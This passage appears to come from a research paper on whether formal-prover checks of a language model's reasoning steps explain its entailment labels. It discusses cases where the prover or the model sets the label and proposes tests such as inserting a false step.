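If the model wrote the steps itself, a pass also shows that it can produce valid reasoning of that kind, though it may not have used that reasoning to choose the label. In Canoğlu and Qara's results, models tended to answer "uncertain" when their steps stopped short of the goal, which suggests that the steps and the label are connected. But this evidence comes from the length of the trees, and the prover's check adds little to it. Most of the models also had a reasoning mode switched on, so they may have chosen the label before writing any steps. A more direct test would be to replace a validated step with a false one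 and ask for the label again.

When the prover sets the label, however, as it did for Bob, the formal proof is the reason for the final answer. It explains the combined system, not the language model, which had answered "uncertain". In Michelle's case, an accurate explanation of the final label would have to mention the contradiction in the translation. The model's own steps all passed and contain no indication of it.

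Provers can still help researchers test a classifier, because a formal proof lists exactly which facts the conclusion needs. For the Rosa pair, those facts include the rule about construction sites and traffic. If the classifier answers "neutral" for the premise "Jose oversees a construction site" and the hypothesis "Jose oversees traffic", the repaired proof probably misdescribes its decision on the Rosa pair.
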